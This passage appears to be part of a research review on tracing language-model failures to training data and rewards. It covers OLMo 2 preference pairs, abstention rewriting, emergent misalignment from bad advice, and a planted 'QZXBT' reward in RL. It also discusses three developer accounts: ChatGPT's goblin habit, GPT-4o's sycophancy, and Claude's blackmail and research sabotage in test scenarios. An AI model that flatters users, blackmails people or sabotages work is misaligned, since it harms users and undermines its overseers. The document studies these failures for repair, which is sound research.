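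They took the activations from layer 20 because steering worked well there. Adding twice the average vector to the earlier model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on prompts with the extra instruction and had little effect on prompts without it. The vector therefore seems to capture this particular failure. The researchers then ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by cosine similarity to the vector.

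The researchers compared this ranking with two others. The first used a gradient-based method, a version of LESS adapted to preference training. For the second, a judge model rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair, and they ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the preferred response was.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, which took 3.2 million responses (100 in each of four conditions for each of 8,000 candidates). The activation and gradient rankings depended on that search, while the judge needed only a description of what to look for. The price difference is therefore smaller for a developer who has to run such a search first.

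### Results of retraining

Xiao and Aranguri either deleted the top-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, so that the rejected response became the preferred one. They then repeated preference training from the same starting checkpoint. The table gives the harmful rate on 120 test prompts, which were separate from the 150 used for the ranking. Without repair, the rate was 7.63%.

| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
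|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

Deleting 30,000 pairs chosen by activations cut the harmful rate by 63%, while deleting the same number at random barely changed it. This is good evidence that the selected pairs contributed to the failure. The other two rankings worked better when fewer pairs were deleted. Deleting the 3,000 pairs ranked highest by the judge, less than 1% of the data, more than halved the rate. Deleting more of the judge's picks did not help further, perhaps because the first 3,000 included most of the openly toxic pairs.

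Swapping 30,000 labels chosen by the activation ranking gave the lowest rate in the table, 1.66%, but part of that improvement may not come from correcting mistakes. Swapping 30,000 labels at random also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, although few of those pairs can have involved harmful requests. Random swaps mislabel about 8% of the data, which probably weakens everything preference training teaches, including this failure.

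The maths results support this explanation. Preference training had raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 53.8% to 72.5%. After 30,000 swaps, accuracy fell to 68.2% with the activation ranking and 68.5% with random swaps. Deletion left accuracy roughly unchanged.

The differences between the methods are less certain than they appear in the table, because the researchers calculated uncertainty across test prompts but not across training runs. Random deletion gave harmful rates between 6.67% and 8.18% with no consistent trend, so a difference of about one percentage point could be noise. With the gradient ranking, deleting 30,000 pairs gave a higher harmful rate than deleting 12,000, even though the 30,000 included all of the 12,000. The larger deletion may have removed useful examples of refusal, or its training run may have turned out worse by chance.

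### Removing whole sources

The preference data also recorded which of the 20 models had written each response. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four models most over-represented in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then deleted every pair that included a response from any of them. The best results came from ranking each pair by its highest similarity to any of the 150 vectors. The harmful rate fell to 1.17%, an 85% reduction, and the maths score did not fall. Ranking by similarity to the average vector identified a slightly different set of four models, and deleting their pairs gave a harmful rate of 2.33%.

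This repair is simple because the developer doesn't have to identify each bad pair. It also deletes much more data. The four models in the best result, two versions of InternLM, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, had written 92,622 of the preferred responses, about a quarter of the total. The four models selected using the judge ranking had written only 32,099, so the lower harmful rate may partly reflect the size of the deletion. A random deletion of the same size would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from size alone.

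Overall, the models were not especially bad sources. Of the preferred responses from the larger InternLM model, 1.44% were among the top 3,000, compared with an average of 0.79% across the data. When the excess is this modest, removing a source makes sense only if the others can cover the same skills.

The study's main limitation is that it tested repairs for one failure in one model family. The researchers found a weakness to harmful role-play when they applied the clustering to OLMo 3, but they did not retrain that model. The method also relies on pairs of responses, and they have not tested it on supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

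### Four ways to change an example

At the start of DPO, every pair pushes the model towards its preferred response and away from the other with the same strength. If that strength is 1, the repairs change it by different amounts, as follows.

| Repair | Strength of the push | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Downweight by half | 0.5 | The example also teaches something useful |
| Delete | 0 | The example is bad, and other data cover what it teaches |
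| Swap the labels | −1 | The rejected response is clearly better |
| Rewrite | Depends on the new text | The developer knows what the model should have learned |

In this simple picture, swapping a label has twice the effect of deleting the pair, but the results for OLMo 2 did not follow this. With the activation ranking, 30,000 swaps lowered the harmful rate by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for deletions. At 3,000 pairs, deletion worked better than swapping.

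Chance may explain why swapping labels did worse than deleting pairs. Another possible explanation is that the top 3,000 included some correctly labelled pairs, which a swap turns into new mistakes. A developer should therefore swap labels only after reading a sample of the pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a small number of corrected pairs can't overcome the bad ones that remain, but this doesn't explain the difference, because the same bad pairs remain after a deletion.

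Supervised fine-tuning examples have only one response, so there is no label to swap. The developer can change an example's weight, which multiplies its loss during training, or replace the response.

### The same examples under different treatments

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these treatments directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 examples. The query was the average log-probability of an abstaining answer to 300 separate questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

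They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples, then took the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600, each 2.5% of the data. According to the estimate, giving more weight to the top examples should make the model abstain more often, while giving more weight to the bottom ones should make it abstain less. In a typical top example, the response declines to give a fictional character's social security number. In one of the bottom examples, the user asks whether the model knows two pieces of music, and the response confidently compares them.

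The researchers deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its responses with stock sentences for either abstaining or agreeing to help. They kept the prompts and data order unchanged, and applied the same treatments to random examples.

Deleting or doubling examples had weak effects, often in the wrong direction. Deleting examples that supposedly discouraged abstention did not reliably increase it, and neither did doubling those that supposedly encouraged it. Using other weights or larger groups gave no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the responses in one group were rewritten as abstentions.

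| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting random examples achieved much less, so the ranking clearly mattered. Rewriting examples into agreement had the opposite effect, and rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect in both directions. On OLMo 2 1B, ranking by influence also gave better examples to rewrite than other rankings did, including TRAK and plain gradient comparisons.

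An activation direction for unanswerable questions was less useful than influence for choosing which examples to rewrite to strengthen abstention. The examples that scored highest on the direction often had an abstaining response already, so rewriting them changed little. Many of the examples selected by influence were related to abstention but had responses that could still be changed.

The effects also changed during training. Rewriting the top examples often produced a large early increase in abstention that later shrank, while the effect of rewriting the bottom examples usually appeared more slowly and was still growing near the end. Gemma was an exception, and its ranking was also unusual because its bottom examples overlapped heavily with the other models' top examples. A developer who tests a repair at a single early checkpoint could therefore choose the wrong group to rewrite.

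These results support using influence to choose which examples to rewrite, but they are discouraging evidence about using it to predict the effect of deleting examples. They also don't show that the original examples caused the models to answer too readily. As Luo and colleagues point out, influence estimates the effect of giving more or less weight to an example's existing response, while rewriting replaces that response with a new one.

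The rewriting was also crude, because the stock sentences did not address the particular question. The models began to decline some questions they could have answered. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 67.7% after the researchers rewrote the bottom examples.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the model's safety score was 0.841 with the original data. Rewriting the top examples as refusals raised it to 0.859, rewriting them as agreement lowered it to 0.416, and deleting them lowered it to 0.825. Choosing the top examples mattered less on some other tests. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the score fell from 0.792 to 0.346 when random examples were rewritten as agreement, and to 0.334 when the top examples were.

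### Unequal contributions to emergent misalignment

Deleting training examples based on their influence does work in some settings. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* tests this on emergent misalignment, using a dataset in which every example is bad. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to 44 general questions were misaligned, up from fewer than 5%.

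The query contrasted better and worse answers to the same question. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, had a judge model score them, and subtracted the question's average score from each score. They weighted each answer's gradient by the result, so answers that scored above and below the average contributed with opposite signs. For each selection of data, they trained 12 models with different starting parameters and data orders, which makes small differences easier to trust than in the studies of OLMo 2.

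| 20% of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random examples | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, even though all of them were bad advice. They had apparently diluted the effect of more damaging examples. But a model trained only on the least influential fifth still became misaligned. Repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same hardly changed the results.

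WildGuard correctly classified all the advice as unsafe, but its scores poorly predicted which examples did the most damage. The researchers also tested a mixture of equal amounts of bad and good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes, yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest.

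To look for a simpler explanation of the ranking, the researchers had a language model rate each piece of advice for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but the relationship was only moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence. Some of the highest-ranked advice was absurd, such as telling a landscaper to learn interior design solely by watching television. One of the lowest-ranked pieces recommended a beginners' course to an experienced engineer, which is unhelpful but not malicious.

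The most damaging examples also differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85, so noise does not explain most of the disagreement. Rankings from other models still helped to filter OLMo's data, but OLMo's own ranking usually worked best. Luo and colleagues had more success using a ranking from OLMo 2 1B to choose which examples to rewrite for three other models. A ranking from another model may be good enough for finding relevant prompts but less reliable for deciding which of many bad examples to delete.

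### When many examples teach the same thing

Even the best ranking in the bad-advice experiment lowered misalignment by only five percentage points. The data contained far more bad advice than was needed to make the model misaligned. Training on a random 5%, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. A filter that caught 90% of the bad advice would still leave 590 examples, about twice as many as in the 5% sample.

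In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ran a test in which they knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and removed half of the data according to several rankings. The probe in the table was trained to recognise the behaviour from the model's activations.

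| Ranking used for removal | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 163 | 0.00% |

The judge did best because it removed nearly all the bad examples. EK-FAC did worse than the activation method even though it left fewer bad examples in the data. This conflicts with EK-FAC's good results on mixed career advice, but the two experiments used different data and test questions, so it is unclear how well EK-FAC picks out the most damaging examples in general. For an obvious fault like risky financial advice, a developer has little reason to choose EK-FAC over a judge that reads the text.

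The same methods mostly failed on habits that nobody had planted. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that the methods ranked highest and trained again. Except for refusal, this rarely reduced a habit more than removing random examples did. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings", but removing the top 10% did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings are valid.

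Training on coding problems alone brought back most of the habits, although some were weaker. The researchers suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned them in midtraining, which includes a lot of text in the style of an AI assistant. On this view, almost any fine-tuning data can prompt the model to act as an assistant, which brings out the habits too. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from a checkpoint before midtraining, which fits this explanation.

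By contrast, training on coding problems did not increase refusal, but adding the examples that the rankings linked to refusal made the model start refusing. So those examples taught the model something that it could not easily learn from the rest of the data.

The headline overstates the evidence on the other habits. The researchers used a short fine-tuning run to save time, and the resulting model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. So differences in a habit could partly reflect how often the model acted as an assistant at all.

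When the training data is redundant, removing a large share of the suspected examples changes little, and training on a small or unrelated share of the data still reproduces the failure. A developer who sees both results should look at earlier training stages or train on new examples of the right behaviour.

Removing data from pretraining can have a lasting effect, at least on specialised knowledge. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers filtered text about biological risks out of the pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, as someone trying to undo the protection might. The models learned from the papers but still did noticeably worse on a test of this knowledge than models pretrained on unfiltered data. The effect probably lasted because specialised facts have fewer possible sources than a habit such as using bold text.

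### When the cause is missing data

Some failures occur because the training data lacks certain examples. A model may answer impossible questions because it has seen too few examples of someone declining to answer. Attribution still ranks the training examples in such a case, since some will always score higher than others, but deleting the top-ranked ones cannot supply the missing examples.

The abstention experiments fit this pattern. Deleting 1,600 examples that supposedly discouraged abstention had no reliable effect, but rewriting them as examples of abstention had a large one. Rewriting random examples increased abstention by a smaller amount in three of the four models, so part of the benefit came from adding abstentions to the data. Tice and colleagues also found, in their work on text about AI, that adding stories about well-behaved systems helped far more than removing existing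 discussion.

Adding examples can also hide a cause that is still in the data. If a model complies with harmful requests because of mislabelled pairs, enough new refusals may outweigh those pairs on the prompts the developer tests, but the pairs could still affect other prompts. In OLMo 2, deletion alone removed most of the failure, which indicates that the main problem was wrong labels rather than a lack of refusals.

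### Side effects on other behaviour

A repair can lower the failure rate by damaging the model in other ways. After 30,000 label swaps, OLMo 2 became worse at school mathematics and refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, which contains safe prompts that look dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 6.8% to 11.2%. Random swaps raised it to 10.8%, so most of the increase came from changing so many labels, not from which pairs were swapped.

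Luo and colleagues also report a decline on XSTest, where a higher score is better rather than worse. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when they rewrote the top examples as refusals, which they interpret as a sign that the model refused too often. But it fell to the same value when they rewrote those examples as agreement, so it can't be measuring excessive refusal alone. A developer would need to read the responses to find out what went wrong in each case.

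If scores on unrelated tasks fall after a targeted change to the training data but not after a random change of the same size, the model was probably also learning something useful from the selected examples. Downweighting or rewriting those examples may preserve more of what was useful than deleting them.

One apparent success in the experiments by Rosser and Lee was a failed training run. Removing the examples that a probe had selected seemed to stop the model from bringing up ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism. But the model's scores on the other six habits were all close to what they had been before fine-tuning, so the run had not turned it into an assistant. If the researchers had tested only the one habit, they would have counted the run as a repair.

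## Tracing failures in reinforcement learning and in deployed models

The preference pairs behind OLMo 2's harmful compliance existed before training began, so researchers could delete some of them and train again. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed dataset, because the model writes the answers it trains on, called rollouts. Training runs in rounds, and the model updated in one round writes the rollouts for the next.

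Like any training example, a rollout changes the model's parameters, but it also changes what the model writes in later training rounds. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls these the optimisation effect and the sampling effect.

### What it means to remove an example

Suppose a model writes 100 answers per round, 2% of them contain the word "goblin" at first, and the reward happens to favour that word. Each goblin answer used in training raises that share by half a percentage point. The table uses invented numbers to show the share at the start of each round.

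| Change to training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% | 4.5% | 6.75% |
| Remove one goblin answer from round 1, keep all later answers | 2% | 2.5% | 4% | 6.25% |
| Remove the same answer, let the model write new later answers | 2% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 5.63% |
| Remove the reward for the word | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

By round 4, removing the answer lowers the share by 0.5 points if the later answers stay the same, and by about 1.1 points if the model writes new ones. Liu and colleagues define influence by dropping one use of one rollout from one training step, replaying the rest of training with the changed model writing its own rollouts, and comparing f for the two finished models. Because sampling is random, measuring a small effect this way would take many replays.

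The bottom row shows why a single example may be the wrong thing to look for. Removing one answer delays the habit by less than half a round, because the reward keeps favouring every new goblin answer the model writes, and only removing the reward prevents the habit.

### Scores within one round and across several

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sampling effect by studying one round at a time. Within a round, the rollouts are fixed, so TracIn's gradient comparison applies. The paper uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the model can change in a round. PPO gives each action an advantage, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the model's usual action in that situation.

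The researchers used two queries. One is the log-probability of a particular action, which suits questions about why the model does something. The other measures overall performance:

f = average of [advantage × log-probability of the action]

This quantity rises when the model becomes more likely to take better-than-average actions and less likely to take worse ones. The average uses actions the model took at the start of the round, so the query stays fixed throughout.

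In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, the most harmful records tended to have wrong advantages. Some bad moves had a high positive advantage, and some good moves had a negative one. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by continuing the game many times from the same positions to get better estimates. The moves were ordinary, so a developer who read only those could easily have missed the fault.

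Discarding harmful records in every round let the model match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across a set of games and control tasks. Discarding records at random did worse than ordinary training, so the scores did identify harmful records. The method also helped make GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, less toxic. It discarded about half of the responses, needed fewer than half as many rounds, and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

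These results show that the scores can find records that hold back learning, but not which records caused a particular behavior in the finished model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because of the sampling effect.

*RL-IF* extends unrolling to follow a removal across rounds. If Δ is the resulting difference in the parameters, each later training step changes it to

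(I − ηH) Δ + B Δ₀

The first term is the same as in ordinary unrolling, with H as the curvature on that step's batch. Δ₀ is the difference at the start of the round, when the model generated the rollouts, and B converts it into a change in the rollouts used for training. B is zero for the rest of the round in which the removal happens, because the model has already generated that round's rollouts.

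Estimating a record's influence only one round ahead can give the wrong sign. In a game about landing a spacecraft, two records that looked harmful at first helped after several more rounds. For two simulated walking robots, Liu and colleagues also tested the scores against retraining, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

| Method | Four-legged robot | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
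| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Accounting for the sampling effect made almost no difference, and the simpler version that ignores it takes less computation. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds. In the goblin example, the sampling effect is half the size of the optimisation effect after two rounds and exceeds it after three. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap grows slowly under certain conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks from round to round, but they do not determine when the sampling effect dominates.

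Most of this work aims to improve training rather than explain failures. For example, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, kept only the rollouts whose gradients agreed with those of reasoning that people preferred. In their main results, their models gave more correct answers than models trained with ordinary PPO in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. A developer investigating a model's habit would need a query for that habit instead of a general measure of quality.

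### A test with a planted reward

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether gradient methods can find the rollouts that caused a specific behaviour. It introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for planting a behaviour during reinforcement learning and checking whether an attribution method finds its cause.

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model was first fine-tuned on ten examples, then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". The rollouts that received the bonus were the planted cause of this behavior.

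In an earlier, similar experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rollouts that had earned the bonus. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. This is good evidence that the bonus rollouts reinforced the behaviour. But the bonus in this experiment lasted throughout training, and in one run the model still gave "QZXBT" about 65% of the time after the removal, because fine-tuning had already taught it the link.

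In the main experiment, Nautiyal first computed one gradient for each training step. He ranked the rollouts by how closely their step's gradient matched the gradient for producing "QZXBT", then ranked them again by the size of the gradient alone, which ignores the behaviour. The table gives the share of top-ranked rollouts that had earned the bonus.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
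| Match with the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The top row's score of more than four times chance does not by itself show success, because ranking by gradient size did about as well. This happened because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group. If four answers all earn a reward of 1, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one of them earns 9 because of the bonus, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others' are about −0.6. The bonus therefore creates large gradients, and both rankings mainly identified the steps in which the model learned anything.

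Among those early steps, every method performed close to chance. The design left little room for a better result, since all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient and even a perfect ranking could have scored only about 0.11 above chance. The planted rollouts all came early in training, so a method that used only recent rollouts, modelled on the one-round framework, found none of them in the full ranking.

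Nautiyal also computed separate gradients for individual rollouts. The training logs held only hashes, short codes that identify a text but cannot reproduce it, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a checkpoint at step 100. By then, 82% to 93% of the model's answers contained "QZXBT". Ranking answers by the probability the model assigned them identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method.

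The next table shows the results corrected for this effect. Each score is the chance that an answer with "QZXBT" ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the behaviour | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

The second run supports the conclusion that the match works and gradient size doesn't, but the first run supports the opposite. The second run's result was also unstable. A fresh set of answers from the same checkpoint lowered the match score from 0.624 to 0.526.

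The results were more consistent for the "QZXBT" tokens alone. In all three runs, their gradient resembled a query built from "QZXBT" in real answers, but not one built by placing the word at the start of a reply. Averaging over a whole answer may therefore hide the signal, much as averaging over whole documents did in Yu and colleagues' work.

The experiment used only one small model, one algorithm and a code word that a text search would find at once. The newly written answers were never used in training, so comparing individual rollouts tests whether gradients can detect the behaviour, not whether they can identify the training data that caused it. The experiment's most useful result is its set of controls. A developer tracing a habit learned in reinforcement learning should check that the method outperforms gradient size and answer probability, and repeat the test with several training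 runs and several sets of answers.

### Three accounts from developers

Companies have published explanations of several failures in their own models. A serving bug once put Thai characters into Claude's answers, but in these cases the companies either ruled out or never suspected that kind of bug. The three accounts below rely on usage figures, training experiments and comparisons of rewards, and none includes scores for individual training examples.

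| Failure | Suspected cause | Main published evidence | Published test of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT | A reward for a "Nerdy" personality | Word counts and a comparison of rewards | No retraining without the reward |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Several changes that together weakened the main reward | A description of the changes | Withdrawal of the whole update |
| Blackmail by Claude in tests | Expectations from pretraining that safety training did not override | Misbehaviour rates for experimental models | Training with added stories and documents |

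### The goblins

OpenAI began looking at the habit in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with them. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not publish the frequencies themselves, so we don't know how common either word was.

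The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the usage data pointed to a source. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A trend in the training text would probably have raised the word's use more evenly across responses.

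The Nerdy instructions alone could have caused the goblin mentions, so OpenAI examined the rewards to see whether training contributed. It used its coding tool Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher.

Comparing answers to the same task controls for differences between tasks. But answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Changing only the creature word and scoring the answer again would separate the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness. The published figure also doesn't show how large the preference was.

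The habit of mentioning goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI applied the reward only with them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI concludes that the style spread from answers with the instructions to answers without them, but a separate cause could also have raised both. Retraining without the Nerdy reward and counting goblin mentions in ordinary answers would test this directly, but OpenAI has published no such experiment.

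A feedback loop may have strengthened the habit further. The reward made creature words more common in rollouts, and OpenAI reused some of the model's output as supervised fine-tuning data. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. An attribution method applied only to that data might have ranked these examples highly and missed the reward that helped produce them.

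OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out data with creature words. Mentions of creatures dropped in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, so the habit's return without the Nerdy instructions is good evidence that the model had learned it in training. As a temporary fix, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction was not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

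Outsiders could check only part of this. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes roughly an hour of testing in which basic one-question chats did not produce the word. It adds that LM Arena, a site where people compare models, had evidence of the habit in its traffic. Neither the testing nor the traffic could show how OpenAI's reward had scored the answers.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

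In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* initially attributed the problem to the company giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

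Withdrawing the update restored the earlier model, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but it doesn't show which change mattered. With three changes, a developer could train all eight combinations and measure sycophancy in each. Removing only one change at a time could mislead, because if the fault required all three, removing any one would prevent it and make that change look like the whole cause. OpenAI published no figures comparing the combinations.

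It also had no measurement of sycophancy to trace, because its pre-release tests did not include one. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but without a score f, nobody could compare earlier versions or measure the effect of each change.

Independent research makes the explanation plausible. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people and models trained on their preferences sometimes prefer flattering answers to truthful ones. A theoretical analysis, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), attributes sycophancy to the preferences rather than to a failure to learn them accurately. The analysis assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no real system has.

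When a reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences, a developer can trace the reward instead of the rollouts. Because the preference data is fixed, ordinary influence functions apply. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested this on a reward model built from Llama 3 8B. In separate experiments, the researchers reversed some preference labels to favour flattering answers or longer ones. Influence functions found the altered labels better than every baseline. However, the method relied on a carefully chosen set of unbiased comparisons for the query, and natural sycophancy may be harder to isolate. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was spread so widely through a preference dataset that filtering it out would have removed much of the data.

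### Blackmail in tests of Claude

In some test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to expectations about AI that the model learned in pretraining. They report more experiments than OpenAI does in either of its accounts, but they do not trace the behaviour to particular documents.

The proposed gap is that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the blackmail scenarios had the model act on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated these scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it predicted an AI character would. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped the Claude character more than how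 the model represents AI in general.

They then trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The Next Web (2026) reported that the fictional AIs faced the same kinds of scenarios as in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues write that the stories were not specifically about blackmail or similar traps. If the stories were unrelated to the tests, the improvement is better evidence that the model's general expectations of AI affect its behaviour.

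The evidence against other causes is weaker. Anthropic ran a smaller version of its later training on a smaller model and found that misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. Kutasov and colleagues take this kind of result as a sign that later training was not the source. But those runs concentrated on safety data and left out most of the training for other abilities, so they can't rule out that training for other abilities spread bad behaviour, which was one of the alternatives the researchers considered.

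Outside Anthropic, Tice and colleagues provide controlled evidence for part of the explanation. Besides removing text about AI and adding friendly examples, they added synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which made their models behave worse. Later training weakened the effects of the pretraining text but did not remove them. Tice and colleagues published their models and data, so others can repeat the work. Their results show that pretraining text can make models behave worse, but not how much it contributed to blackmail by Claude.

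Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never used blackmail in these tests. Haiku 4.5's result is weak evidence about the original cause, because Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. The same kind of training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A model that never uses blackmail may still fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

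### What outsiders would need

Anyone who doubts the explanation for OLMo 2's harmful compliance can download the preference pairs, remove the suspected ones and retrain from the same checkpoint. Outsiders can test the versions of ChatGPT and Claude that the companies still offer, but not the rewards, the training data or the experimental models. After OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, the public could no longer measure its sycophancy.

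An independent check of a failure learned in reinforcement learning would need the text of the rollouts, the checkpoint that generated each one, and the score and weight of each part of the reward. Publishing only the final dataset would not be enough. Nautiyal's experiment shows how easily a developer can lose this record, since even that experiment's logs did not include the rollout text. A company that can't release this material could still let an outside evaluator repeat the key comparison, such as training with and without the Nerdy reward, and publish the result.
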